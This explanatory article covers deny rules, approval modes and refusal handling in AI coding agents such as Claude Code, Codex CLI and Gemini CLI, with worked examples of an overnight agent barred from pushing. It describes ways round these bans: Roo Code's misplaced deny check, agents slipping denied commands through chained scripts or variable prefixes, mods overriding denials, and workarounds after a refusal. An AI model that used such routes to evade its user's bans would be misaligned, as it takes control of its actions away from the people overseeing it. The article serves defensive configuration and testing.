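# Deny rules and refusal messages in AI coding agents, including autonomous modes

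## Tool calls, permission rules and autonomous modes

An AI coding agent is a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that lets it work on a software project by reading and editing files, running terminal commands, fetching web pages and calling outside services. Well-known examples in 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and the code editor Cursor. The model only produces text, so the harness carries out the actions, and it can also block them. A deny rule is a pattern that a user or an organisation writes in advance, and the harness blocks any action that matches it.

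A deny rule appears to be a hard prohibition, a ban that holds whatever the model decides and whichever mode is on. How fully it holds depends on how each harness interprets its rules. This varies between products and releases, so the dates and version numbers below matter.

### One cycle of the agent

The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments (for instance, the shell tool with the command `npm test`). The harness checks the request against the rules and the current mode, then runs the command, asks a person, or refuses. If the command runs, the harness adds the output to the conversation, and the model receives it on its next turn. The blog post *Codex Source Dive (V)* describes the same loop in Codex. If the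 harness refuses, the command never starts, and the model receives a refusal message instead of the output.

Google's *Policy engine*, the Gemini CLI documentation as of 14 August 2026, describes how the harness checks a tool call. The harness converts the call's arguments into a line of text in a fixed format, then compares the tool's name and that text with its rules, starting with the highest-priority rule. The first matching rule determines whether the result is `allow`, `deny` or `ask_user`. A deny rule can include a `denyMessage`, such as "Deletion is permanent", which the harness returns to both the model and the user. The harness runs this check before the command starts, so it checks the request as written, not the command's effects.

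Suppose a developer leaves an agent running overnight to fix a failing test. She wants it to commit its work with git, the version-control program, but not to push it. A commit saves a change in the local copy of the project, where she can still undo it in the morning. A push sends the commits to a shared server, where colleagues and automated build systems may pick them up within minutes. She therefore allows git commands in general and denies `git push`. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* (26 August 2026) gives this pair of rules as an example for Copilot CLI: `--allow-tool='shell(git:*)' --deny-tool='shell(git push)'`.

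The agent runs the tests, reads the failure, edits a file, runs the tests again and commits the fix. The harness allows each of these tool calls. The model then proposes `git push`, a natural next step. This call matches the deny rule, so the harness refuses it and the commit stays on the developer's machine. The refusal blocks only that call, so the task remains open and the model can keep working for the rest of the night with the refusal message in its context. It may report that the fix is ready for review, make the same call again (a retry), or try a different call that aims at the effect the push would have had (a workaround).

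### Allow, ask and deny rules

In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it on 25 November 2026, an allow rule lets matching calls run without asking, an ask rule makes the harness ask a person first, and a deny rule makes it refuse the call. A rule consists of a tool's name, usually followed by a pattern in parentheses. The developer's pair would be `Bash(git *)` in the allow list and `Bash(git push *)` in the deny list, where Bash is the shell and the asterisk stands for any text. OpenAI's *Command line options* (22 May 2026) describes rule files for Codex CLI with equivalent outcomes, which allow a command, prompt the user or block it. Copilot CLI asks by default before using any tool that could modify the system, and its allow and deny options change that default. If a call matches a deny rule and any other rule, as `git push` does here, the deny rule takes precedence in both Claude Code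 and Copilot CLI.

An ask rule only works if someone is there to answer the prompt. When Gemini CLI runs without an interactive session, it treats `ask_user` as a denial. Claude Code does the same in `dontAsk` mode, which Anthropic (24 November 2026) recommends for automated pipelines. In an ordinary terminal session, the prompt may wait for an answer. An ask rule on `git push` would therefore have no advantage over a deny rule in the overnight run, because it would either stall the agent until morning or block the push.

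A deny rule can block a whole tool or only some uses of it. In Claude Code, a rule that names a whole tool, such as `Bash` alone, removes the tool from the model's context, so the model has no shell to call. Gemini CLI likewise hides a tool when the deny rule has no pattern for its arguments. Copilot CLI has a separate option for this, `--excluded-tools`. GitHub explains that a model that can see a tool may try to use it and be denied, which wastes an interaction. The developer can't block the whole shell, because the agent needs it to run the tests. Her agent can therefore attempt a forbidden command in the middle of its work, so the wording of the refusal message matters.

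### Rules and instructions

She could also have typed "do not push" into the prompt or put it in a project file such as CLAUDE.md, whose contents Claude Code gives to the model as standing guidance. The model may well comply. But according to Anthropic, permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model, while instructions in a prompt or CLAUDE.md influence what the model tries but don't change what Claude Code permits. An instruction fails if the model overlooks it, misjudges whether it applies, or follows hostile text in a web page that contradicts it. None of these affects a deny rule, because Claude Code compares the call with the rule's pattern regardless of the model's reasoning.

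Some controls fall between the two and are easy to mistake for rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges many pending calls in place of a person. By default it permits pushes to most branches of the repository in which the agent is working, but if the user has said "don't push" in the conversation, it treats that as a reason to block them. The instruction is not stored as a rule. The classifier rereads it in the transcript at each check, and Anthropic warns that it can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. This can easily happen when an agent works overnight.

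In Cursor, the `block_instructions` that a user can list in `permissions.json` are plain-English instructions to the reviewing model, though they look like deny rules. Cursor's *Run Modes* (24 November 2026) says they describe actions the model should "lean toward blocking", and that the model can allow a call the user would have blocked. Whether a configuration entry is a rule or an instruction therefore depends on what reads it, not on the file's name.

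Instructions are still useful. Anthropic suggests describing acceptable commands in CLAUDE.md and pairing the description with something that enforces it. In the developer's case, an instruction to commit the fix and leave it for review would probably prevent a refused call. It would also specify when the job is finished, which the pattern `git push *` alone does not.

### Autonomous modes

An autonomous mode is any setting in which most tool calls run without asking a person. Developers often call it yolo mode, after "you only live once", and usually turn it on because they are tired of approving requests. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) describes dozens of prompts for a single feature, each interrupting the developer's other work, and says tired people approve requests they should have refused. Docker sells isolated environments for agents and offers no measurements, so its count is best read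 as an illustration. Makers of agents report the same problem. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI post, says Codex users used to choose between a default mode that needs frequent human approval and a full-access mode that removes this friction but reduces oversight.

The other reason to turn off permission prompts is that nobody is there to answer them. A developer may want to come back to a finished pull request, or to run several agents at once on different tasks. A scripted run cannot show prompts at all. From version 2.1.302, Claude Code starts scripted runs in manual mode unless the user sets another mode, and it denies any call that needs approval if the user hasn't arranged that approval in advance. To get the work done, the user has to grant any needed permissions beforehand, and the quickest way is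 to turn off all prompts.

Each product has its own name for the switch, and most of these names are in the makers' documentation. For Gemini CLI, Google names the mode, and Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, a rule for detecting risky launches of these tools, lists the flags that start it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* covers the switch in Codex.

| Product | Switch | Effect | Documentation as of |
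|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, equivalent to the mode `bypassPermissions` | Turns off permission prompts and safety checks, with a few exceptions | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
| Codex CLI | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, alias `--yolo` | Turns off approval prompts and the sandbox | OpenAI, 26 May 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Approval mode `yolo` (`--yolo`, `-y` or `--approval-mode=yolo`) | Approves all tools automatically | Google, 14 August 2026 |
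| GitHub Copilot CLI | `--allow-all`, alias `--yolo` | Allows all tools, file paths and web addresses | GitHub, 26 August 2026 |
| Cursor | "Run Everything", in the settings | Runs every call without sandbox or reviewing model | Cursor, 24 November 2026 |

Modes that share this nickname differ in what they turn off. In Codex CLI, `--yolo` also removes the sandbox, the operating-system limits on what a running command can read, write or reach over the network. A Codex user who wants to remove only the prompts can set `--ask-for-approval never` and keep the sandbox. Lists of these flags also go out of date quickly. Docker's post of 3 September 2026 still lists `--full-auto` for Codex, although OpenAI had marked that flag as deprecated by May. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an independent blog post of 31 August, reports that OpenAI has removed it.

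Two of the five products now start in, or recommend, a mode with few permission prompts. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. Cursor made Auto-review, which uses a reviewing model, the recommended default in version 3.6 on 29 May 2026, a week after deprecating the mode that asked for permission every time. Many people will therefore run an agent with few permission prompts without ever having turned on an option with "dangerously" in its name.

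### Four conditions for a hard prohibition

In its documentation on permission modes, Anthropic advises users who want "a hard guarantee" to add a deny rule instead of relying on a remark in the conversation. But in its documentation on permission rules, it cautions that a deny rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Both statements can be true because they concern different ways a ban might fail. The four conditions below distinguish these ways. They are a working test drawn from the qualifications that vendors attach to their own rules, not an established standard.

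1. Nothing that the harness evaluates later overrides the rule. After a deny rule matches, the harness may still consult allow rules, a hook (a user's own script that runs before a tool call), an installed extension or a reviewing model. If any of these can turn the refusal into an approval, the rule is only a default.

2. The rule covers the act the user meant to forbid. The developer means that no commit should leave her machine. Her rule is a pattern for commands that begin with `git push`, and Anthropic notes that the pattern does not match a push written in another form.

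3. The rule applies in every mode. Anthropic and GitHub both state that deny rules hold when the prompts are off. In Gemini CLI the writer of a rule can restrict it to named modes, so a ban that works in the default mode may lapse in `yolo`.

4. Neither the agent nor the project it works on can change the rule. An agent that edits files might edit the file that contains its own restrictions, and a downloaded project can bring settings with it. A person who starts a Codex run with `--ignore-rules`, which skips the user's and the project's rule files, is a different matter, since that person has chosen to lift the ban.

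Three of these questions are about the harness, and careful reading of the documentation or an afternoon of testing can settle them for a given version. Whether the rule covers the intended act also depends on what the user wants to prevent. The rule `git push *` may be enough for a developer who only wants to stop the agent's habitual push at the end of a task, but it falls well short if her employer requires that no source code leave the building.

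## How a deny rule takes precedence over approvals

When the developer's agent proposes `git push`, the call matches both of her rules, so the harness needs a fixed way to choose between them. Her ban meets the first of the four conditions only if the deny rule always takes precedence, whatever else she or anyone else has configured.

### The order deny, ask, allow

Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match in that order decides. According to Anthropic, a more specific rule gains no advantage from being specific. For its Agent SDK, a library for building programs on top of Claude Code, Anthropic also documents where the permission mode comes in, which is after the ask rules and before the allow rules. Leaving aside hooks and the peculiarities of single modes, the procedure is:

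```
decide(call):
  if any deny rule matches the call        -> refuse
  else if any ask rule matches the call    -> ask a person
  else if the mode approves the call       -> run
  else if any allow rule matches the call  -> run
  else                                     -> ask a person
```

In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses wherever this procedure would ask a person.

Suppose the developer adds two rules to her original pair. She puts `Bash(git reset *)` in the ask list because a reset can discard uncommitted work, and `Bash(git push --dry-run *)` in the allow list because a dry run only reports what a push would send. In a mode that doesn't automatically approve any of these commands, the agent handles four calls as follows.

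| Call | Matching deny rule | Matching ask rule | Matching allow rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git commit -m "Fix test"` | none | none | `git *` | Runs |
| `git reset --hard` | none | `git reset *` | `git *` | Claude Code asks a person |
| `git push origin main` | `git push *` | none | `git *` | Claude Code refuses |
| `git push --dry-run origin main` | `git push *` | none | `git *` and `git push --dry-run *` | Claude Code refuses |

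This order can block harmless commands, such as the dry run. She wrote an allow rule for exactly that case, but the broad deny rule also covers it, and in Claude Code an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

In return, she gets a guarantee that a new deny rule never lets more calls run. Let D, Q and A be the sets of calls that her deny, ask and allow rules match, and let M be the set of calls that the current mode approves by itself. The agent runs a call without asking if the call is in (A ∪ M) \ (D ∪ Q), meaning in A or M but in neither D nor Q. A new deny rule either enlarges D or leaves it unchanged, and the formula subtracts D, so the rule can't add calls to this set. Calls that run after a person approves them also come from outside D, so the rule can't add to those either. She can therefore add a deny rule without first reading the rest of the configuration. She can even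 do it while the agent is working, because a rule added through the `/permissions` dialog applies from the next tool call.

This guarantee covers permission for individual calls. It doesn't mean that the agent will do less overall, because after a refusal the model may propose a permitted call it would not otherwise have made.

Deny rules also take precedence when a command joins several others. Claude Code refuses the whole line if any part is denied, and runs it without a prompt only if every part is approved. For example, if a deny rule covers `git push`, Claude Code refuses all of `npm test && git push`, including the tests.

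An entry in the deny list can also unblock files that an earlier entry blocked. Rules about file paths follow the syntax of `.gitignore`, the file in which git users list what to leave out of version control, and in that syntax a pattern that starts with `!` makes an exception to earlier patterns. If the developer writes `Read(*.env)` and then `Read(!sample.env)`, Claude Code blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exception applies only to earlier rules in the same settings source, and it can't unblock a file inside a directory that a rule blocks as a whole.

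### Other ways to settle a conflict

Many harnesses keep approved and denied commands in two lists, but the lists alone don't show which one prevails when a command matches both. The sample configuration in IBM's *Approval settings*, for its Bob Shell agent, approves `git diff` and denies `rm`, so its lists don't overlap. Users tend to learn which list prevails when they first want an exception.

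Roo Code, a coding agent for the VS Code editor, applies the rule with the longest matching prefix. According to the description of GitHub pull request 12293 (2026), an allow entry for `rm -i`, which asks before deleting each file, overrides a deny entry for `rm`. Under this scheme, the developer's allow entry for `git push --dry-run` would override her deny entry for `git push`. But if she had clicked "always allow" on `git push origin` months ago and forgotten about it, that entry would also override the deny rule she writes today, and the deny list would not show the conflict.

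Gemini CLI ranks its rules by numbered priorities, and the highest-priority match decides. The developer could give the dry run a higher number than the ban on pushing, and the ban a higher number than git commands in general. This allows any pattern of exceptions, including exceptions to exceptions. But each number has meaning only relative to the others. If a colleague later adds an allow rule for git with an even higher number, pushes run again even though the deny rule hasn't changed. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for such programs, calls priorities "flexible; easy to misorder".

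A harness can also read its rules from top to bottom and let the last match win, as git does with `.gitignore` and Claude Code does with its `!` patterns. People who know the convention can then write a general rule followed by its exceptions, which is a natural way to set out a policy. But because order matters, sorting the file or merging it with another can change what it permits. If the harness saved each new approval at the end of the file, every approval would override any conflicting ban above it.

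Adding a deny rule can't let more calls run under any of these three schemes either. One rule decides each call, so if the new rule decides it, the harness refuses the call, and otherwise the outcome is unchanged. Checking deny rules first, as Claude Code does, also keeps later approvals from undoing a ban, because the deny rules alone determine whether a call is banned. Under the other schemes, a new approval can disable an existing ban, so an auditor who wants to know whether the agent can push has to read every rule. With Claude Code's order, she only needs to read the deny list. For a rule meant as a prohibition, this seems worth more than the lost dry run, particularly as a hook can restore the exception.

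### Roo Code's misplaced check

A rule for resolving conflicts between denials and approvals works only if the harness checks the deny list. Roo Code (2025) introduced its command denylist in version 3.23.8, on 13 July 2025, as an "always reject" option that complements automatic approval. Pull request 12293 aimed to fix code in which the harness checked this list only if the user had turned on automatic command execution (`alwaysAllowExecute`).

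Contrary to what a cautious user would expect, the deny list did not work for someone who had turned automatic execution off to review each command. The harness would still have asked her to approve a denied command before running it, but only as an ordinary approval request. She had written the ban so that she would not have to make that decision each time, and now it depended on her noticing the command, perhaps in the middle of a long script. According to the pull request, agents could also get past the list by wrapping a denied command in a chain or a multi-line script.

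A project bot proposed the fix on 8 May 2026. The fix moved the eight-line deny check ahead of the automatic-approval checks, so that the harness would refuse a denied command regardless of the approval settings. It also added 17 tests, including one for the multi-line script in the original bug report, and kept the longest-prefix rule. On the same day, in GitHub pull request 12297 (2026), the bot proposed a yellow banner that would tell the user which part of a command had triggered the denial.

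Roo Code (2026) announced on 20 April that it would archive the extension's repository on 15 May. The repair was still an unmerged draft on 12 May, and so was the banner on 14 May. It is unconfirmed whether the maintainers merged the repair before the archive date, so it is safest to assume that the extension still has the defect. The maintainers advise against running it at all. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-81836*, an entry on a different vulnerability, quotes them as saying that they archived the repository and no longer support the project.

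The deny list held the right commands, and the function that compared commands with it could already split chained commands. The mistake was to treat the list as a refinement of automatic approval and check it after deciding that approval might be automatic. Deny rules can limit that decision only if they are checked first.

### User, project and organisation rules

Claude Code reads rules from five levels: the developer's user settings, a project settings file she shares with colleagues, a local file for her alone in that project, the command line, and managed settings, which an organisation's administrators install. For most settings, a higher level overrides a lower one, but if any level denies a call, no other level can allow it. For example, if either her user settings or the shared project file denies pushes, they stay denied even if the other allows them. Likewise, the command-line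 option `--allowedTools` can't override a managed deny rule, though `--disallowedTools` can add further denials.

An administrator can change this with a key called `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes managed settings the only settings that can supply permission rules. By Anthropic's description, this would remove a developer's own deny rules along with her allow rules. A company that sets the key to stop employees from loosening the policy should therefore check that its own deny list covers the bans those employees had written for themselves.

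Project settings need more care than other settings because strangers may have written them. Someone who downloads a repository also downloads its `.claude/settings.json`. If Claude Code applied the allow rules in that file at once, the repository's author could grant the agent permission to run commands on the user's machine. Claude Code therefore holds back a project's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them and asks whether to trust the folder, though it applies deny and ask rules immediately.

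The difference in treatment follows from the decision procedure. A stranger's deny rule can only remove calls from the set that runs, so it gives him no power over the machine. It also can't re-allow calls that the user's or the organisation's rules deny, because a `!` pattern in the project's file has no effect on those rules. He can still inconvenience the user. For instance, a project that denied its own test command could leave an agent to commit untested work.

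Scripted runs never show the trust dialog. In a folder that the user hasn't trusted, Claude Code skips the project's allow rules and prints a warning, even if the user has trusted a parent folder. An overnight run in a fresh copy of a repository may therefore stop at commands the project file appears to permit. The local settings file is normally the user's own, so Claude Code applies its allow rules without requiring the user to trust the folder. But if git tracks the file, it came with the repository, and Claude Code treats it like the shared project file.

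Joshi describes a designer's options. A harness can merge rules from all sources, which is simple but lets a repository grant itself permissions. It can accept new permissions only from the user's own files, which is safe but makes shared configuration less useful. Claude Code takes a middle course and accepts new permissions from a project once the user trusts the folder. This control is coarse, though, because one answer in the trust dialog activates every allow rule it lists.

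The file that contains the ban on pushing also determines where the ban applies. A deny rule in one project's settings protects only that project. If the user moves the session to another directory with `/cd`, Claude Code applies the new directory's project rules. A developer who never wants an agent to push should put the rule in her user settings.

### Hooks and mods

A hook can refuse calls that no pattern describes. Claude Code runs PreToolUse hooks before it checks any rules and passes each hook the pending call. If a hook exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call, even if an allow rule matches or the session is in `bypassPermissions` mode. In the formula above, D also includes the calls that hooks refuse.

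When a hook returns "allow", Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules, and a match in either overrides the hook's approval. The approval can therefore only skip a prompt that no rule requires. The first condition requires this limit, because otherwise a script written to reduce interruptions could accidentally cancel a ban.

The developer can also use a hook to allow her dry run. She can remove the deny rule for `git push *`, keep the general permission for git, and write a hook that refuses every push except a dry run. Anthropic recommends the same arrangement to users who want to allow all shell commands except a few. The deny rule was short and had a known gap, while the hook depends on her script reading the command correctly, which she must test herself.

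Anthropic documents one case in which an approval overrides a deny rule. A Claude Code plugin can contain a mod, a type of extension that can make its own decision on a pending call after the hooks have run. If the machine has managed settings or the session runs on a Team or Enterprise login, a deny rule still overrides a mod's approval by default, though the organisation can change that default. Otherwise, according to the documentation as of 25 November 2026, the mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or a hook has blocked. It can also approve a call for which an ask rule would have prompted the user, without the prompt appearing.

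This protection doesn't cover many individual users, such as a developer with a personal subscription and no managed settings. It also doesn't cover a developer whose session uses an API key, as scripted runs may well do, even if a Team login is stored on the same machine. In these sessions, a mod can override the developer's rule against pushing, but other rules, hooks and modes cannot.

The seriousness of this depends on which mods the user has installed. She may not know that a mod she installed for a particular feature can overrule her deny list, and the list looks the same before and after, though one could argue that installing a mod is itself a decision about permissions. Anthropic's statement that no other level can allow a denied tool covers only settings files and command-line arguments. So on a machine without managed settings or a qualifying login, Claude Code meets the first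 condition only if no installed mod approves calls. The user can ensure this by checking her plugins before she leaves the agent alone.

Relying on `dontAsk` mode instead of a deny rule is weaker still, because in every setup, including a managed one, a mod can approve a call that only the mode would have refused. An organisation that wants to forbid pushes should write a deny rule even if its agents already run in `dontAsk` mode, which refuses anything without prior approval.

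### Hidden tools and blocked calls

A deny rule for a whole tool works before the model makes a call, by hiding the tool from the model. Writing `Bash(*)` has the same effect as writing `Bash`, although it looks like a pattern for particular commands. A wildcard in the tool's name can hide a whole group. For example, `mcp__*` hides every tool that comes from an outside service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting such services to agents. Claude Code ignores allow rules that broad, such as `mcp__*`, and requires the name of a particular server, which prevents users from approving tools they haven't yet connected.

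Suppose the developer's agent has a shell and a GitHub connection that can change files in the shared repository. The overnight task doesn't need the connection, so she can deny the whole server. That removes a route by which work could leave her machine, and she doesn't have to predict what arguments the model would use. She can't deny the shell outright, so she has to block particular calls and accept that a rule will miss any call that doesn't match its pattern.

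| | Deny the whole tool | Deny some of its calls |
|---|---|---|
| Example | `mcp__github__*` | `Bash(git push *)` |
| What the model has | No such tool | The tool, with its other uses intact |
| When the rule takes effect | Before the model proposes a call | When the model proposes a matching call |
| Main weakness | The agent loses the harmless uses too | A call may have the forbidden effect without matching the pattern |

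Hiding a tool doesn't necessarily remove the ability it provides. In Anthropic's example, an agent that can't use the built-in tool for fetching web pages can still reach any address through the shell if it is allowed to run a download program there. A user also can't remove the EndConversation tool while any other tool remains. In Anthropic's Cowork, where the agent runs shell commands through a different tool, Claude Code applies a deny rule for all of Bash to that tool as well, but it doesn't extend an allow rule for Bash in the same way.

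### Invariants for refusals

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (November 2026), Joshi tries to write such decisions down as invariants, statements that should hold in every run and that a test can check. The catalogue draws mainly on Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built, and on manual testing of ten others. It labels an invariant "tested" if it had a passing test in Crewroom when Joshi recorded the evidence, "believed" if the support is weaker, and "open" if it is unresolved or proved false in Crewroom. Five of the invariants concern how refusals and permissions combine.

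| Invariant, in short | Status in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| The harness decides refusals before it consults the mode, hooks, an automatic checker or a person | Open: found false |
| No later layer turns a refusal or an ask rule into an approval | Tested |
| A project's allow rules take effect only after the user trusts the folder | Tested |
| Nothing in a project's files runs or grants rights before the user trusts the folder | Tested |
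| Every refusal message names its source and states that the action did not happen | Tested |

The first two requirements guard against different faults. Roo Code's defect broke the first, because a setting for automatic approval determined whether the harness checked the deny list. It did not clearly break the second, because the harness had never refused the command and a later layer had no refusal to reverse. In Claude Code's exception for mods, by contrast, the deny rule refuses the call and a later layer approves it. A harness that satisfied only one of the two requirements could still let a denied call through.

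Read strictly, the first invariant also rules out Claude Code's normal order, in which hooks run before the deny rules. That seems stricter than a user needs. A hook that runs early doesn't weaken the ban as long as its approval can't end the permission check, and according to Claude Code's documentation, it can't. The first condition requires only that no approval takes effect before the deny check or reverses its result afterward. Checking the deny rules first does have practical advantages, because the harness wouldn't run the user's scripts or interrupt a person over a call it was going to refuse anyway.

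Joshi reports that the first invariant fails in Crewroom but doesn't describe the fault, so a reader can't tell whether it resembles Roo Code's. The evidence for the other invariants is also modest, because Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and did the scoring without a second rater, and "tested" refers only to that one private program. Still, Joshi had written that refusals come first and then found that the harness did not follow the rule, which suggests that documentation alone is weak evidence of whether any product checks refusals first.

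The catalogue's proposed test covers every combination of rule type, mode, hook response, and whether the automatic checker has marked the call as dangerous. The strongest refusal should take precedence in all of them. The developer needs only a small part of this test. She can point the agent at a disposable repository, add a hook that returns "allow" for every call, and have the agent attempt a push in each mode she intends to use, with her usual plugins installed. If a commit reaches the server in any of these runs, something in her setup overrides the deny rule.

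## What a deny rule matches and what it misses

A deny rule takes precedence only for the calls it matches. The second condition, that the rule covers the act the user meant to forbid, depends on how the harness compares the rule with a call. As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic documents this comparison in detail for Claude Code.

### Matching a command

Claude Code compares a Bash rule with the text of the whole command. An asterisk can match text that includes spaces, but the rest of the pattern has to appear as written. `Bash(git log *)` matches `git log` with any arguments, while `Bash(git log)` matches only that exact command. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls` with or without arguments. Without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also matches other programs whose names begin with "ls", such as `lsof`.

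An asterisk in the middle of a pattern can match more than its author intended. In `Bash(git * main)`, which appears to concern the main branch, the asterisk matches every git subcommand and any option before it, including one that makes git run another program. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still used this pattern as a sample allow rule. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules of this form, as Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reported on 26 August.

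Claude Code also prepares the command before comparing it:

1. It splits the line at operators such as `&&` and `;`, and it picks out commands nested inside a loop or inside another command.
2. It strips a fixed set of wrappers, which are programs that run another command under some condition. One of them is `timeout`, which stops a command after a set time.
3. It skips variable assignments at the front, such as `NODE_ENV=test`, within limits that differ between allow and deny rules.

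Suppose the agent proposes `npm test && timeout 60 git push origin main`. Claude Code splits the line at `&&`, strips `timeout 60`, and checks `git push origin main` against the developer's deny rule. The rule matches, so Claude Code refuses the whole line.

Users can't add to the set of wrappers, and it doesn't include some programs that launch commands, such as tools that prepare a development environment. Claude Code leaves these programs in the command text, so a deny rule for the inner command doesn't match.

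### Why deny rules match more broadly

The same pattern can match more calls in a deny list than in an allow list. Anthropic documents three cases of this besides the treatment of compound commands.

| Case | An allow rule matches if | A deny rule matches if |
|---|---|---|
| A variable assignment comes before the command | The variable is one that Claude Code knows to be safe, and the command fits the pattern | The command fits the pattern, whatever the variable |
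| The pattern is a single folder name, such as `secrets/**` | The folder lies directly in the current directory | A folder of that name lies at any depth below the current directory |
| The path leads through a symbolic link | Both the requested path and the file it leads to fit the pattern | Either of them fits |

An assignment can change what a command does, such as by changing where the shell looks for programs, so approving `npm test` does not necessarily mean approving it under every possible setting. But a user who bans a command almost certainly means the ban to hold whatever comes before it. *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum about version 1.2.1, reports that the agent started a program on the deny list by putting an assignment before its name. This is a single report, and the user could not say how to reproduce the problem, but Claude Code's broader reading of deny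 rules closes the gap it describes.

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or folder. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that checking names is not enough, because a path can begin inside the project and lead to something outside it. In Anthropic's example, the user allows reading in `./project` and denies reading in `~/.ssh`, where login keys are usually stored, and a link inside the project points to one of the keys. The allow rule doesn't apply, even though the link is in `./project`, because the key is outside that folder. The deny rule applies because the key is in `~/.ssh`.

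Anthropic needed several releases to make Claude Code's deny rules handle symbolic links correctly. Before version 1.0.120, Claude Code didn't account for symbolic links when it checked deny rules, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), a vulnerability database entry. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records a similar fault, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.7. Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule whose path went through a linked directory still missed files that the agent requested by their real path.

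Claude Code deliberately treats a doubtful call as matching a deny rule but not an allow rule, which is the safer choice. An allow rule that matches too much can let the agent run something nobody approved, and the user may not be able to undo it, whereas a deny rule that matches too much blocks a harmless call, and the user can narrow the rule. Treating doubtful calls this way can't add to the calls that run without asking.

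In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule can match a single tool parameter, such as the model the agent picks for a helper agent. An allow rule can't, because one acceptable value doesn't show that the rest of the call is safe. Since version 2.1.228, a deny rule for reading, such as `Read(./secrets/**)`, also stops the Edit and Write tools from changing or creating files in the paths it matches.

### Where a path pattern begins

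The first characters of a file rule's pattern determine its anchor, the directory where the pattern starts. A pattern beginning with `//` starts at the root of the file system, one beginning with `~/` starts at the user's home directory, and one beginning with `./` or no prefix starts at the current directory. A pattern beginning with a single `/` starts at a directory that depends on which settings file holds the rule. The single slash is easy to misread because it normally means the root on Linux and macOS.

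A bare file name matches at any depth below its anchor, so `Read(.env)` covers every file called `.env` in the current directory and its subdirectories, but not one in a parent directory or another project.

Suppose the developer has a project in `~/shop`, a git repository on a Linux machine, and writes the deny rule `Read(/secrets/**)` to keep the agent out of the project's `secrets` folder. Going by Anthropic's description of anchors and of where Claude Code looks for settings, the rule covers the following folders.

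| File that holds the rule | Session started in `~/shop` | Session started in `~/shop/api` |
|---|---|---|
| Her user settings, `~/.claude/settings.json` | `~/.claude/secrets` | `~/.claude/secrets` |
| The shared project settings, `~/shop/.claude/settings.json` | `~/shop/secrets` | None, because Claude Code doesn't load this file |
| Her local settings, `~/shop/.claude/settings.local.json` | `~/shop/secrets` | `~/shop/api/secrets` |

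Only two of the six combinations protect the folder she meant. In her user settings, where she would likely put a ban meant for every project, the rule applies to a folder that probably doesn't exist. If she starts the agent one level down, the shared rule is missing and the local rule applies relative to the new starting folder. She could instead write `Read(~/shop/secrets/**)` in her user settings, which names the same folder wherever the session starts.

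Anthropic has changed its description of the single slash. In May 2026, it described a single-slash pattern as starting at the project root, with no exception for user settings. Developers who learned the syntax then should check any single-slash rules they wrote outside a project.

Some rules look valid but match no calls. Claude Code accepts `Write(docs/**)` in the deny list but never compares a file operation with it, because it checks all edits against `Edit` rules. The user has to write `Edit(docs/**)` instead.

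### A rule that guarded the wrong repository

Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, describes the effect of a wrong anchor in a real project. She was building training material for secure software development in two repositories, one for the code and one for the lessons, and both had a `content` folder. To protect the one in the code repository, she had committed the deny rule `Edit(./content/**)` to that repository's settings.

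Her session started in the code repository and then moved to the lessons. Because the pattern began with `./`, it was relative to the current directory. After the move, Claude Code refused edits to the `content` folder in the lessons, the one place where the agent had to work, and no longer blocked edits to the one in the code repository. A second rule with the same prefix also stopped blocking reads of the code repository's `.env` file.

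She first mistook the refusals for a content-safety check, because the lessons deliberately contain fake credentials and insecure code, and she told the agent to loosen the rule. The agent later traced the refusals to the settings file.

Replacing `./content/**` with `/content/**` would tie the rule to the directory where the session starts. This helps only if every session starts in the code repository, and Bell Main did not make the change until she could test it. She planned to try an edit and a shell write to the protected folder from the repository's root, a subfolder and the other repository. Each attempt should be refused. A pattern that begins with `//` would work from any directory on her machine, but not for a colleague who keeps the repository under a different path.

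### Text and effect

Bell Main could fix her rule by choosing a better anchor, but any pattern would still match the text of a call, while the user cares about its effect. Calls with different texts can have the same effect. A call that starts a script has the same text whatever the script does, so the harness may check the call without ever seeing the forbidden act. As long as the agent has a general-purpose shell, a list of forbidden texts can't guarantee that a given effect won't occur.

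Chen and Lin (2026) formalize this in *One Goal, Many Commands*. Let E be the set of calls that would produce some effect on a particular machine, and let D again be the set of calls that the deny rules match. The deny list fully blocks the effect if D contains every call in E, and blocks it incompletely if D contains only some of them. The user controls D, but E depends on the machine's installed programs and files, so it can grow when someone installs a program or writes a script, while D stays the same.

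A strict allow list doesn't fully solve the problem. If the developer permitted only the test command in the shell, the tests would still run code that the agent had just edited, and the text of the command would be the same before and after the edit.

Chen and Lin also measured how complete real deny lists are. They collected 1,709 lists for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from public GitHub repositories. A language model proposed ways to use the programs on a standard Linux system to read, write, create, delete or copy files, or to change their permissions or ownership. Chen and Lin ran each proposal in a sandbox to confirm that it worked. For each of these seven effects, they then checked whether the lists that blocked at least one command producing it let another through. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of those lists did, depending on the effect.

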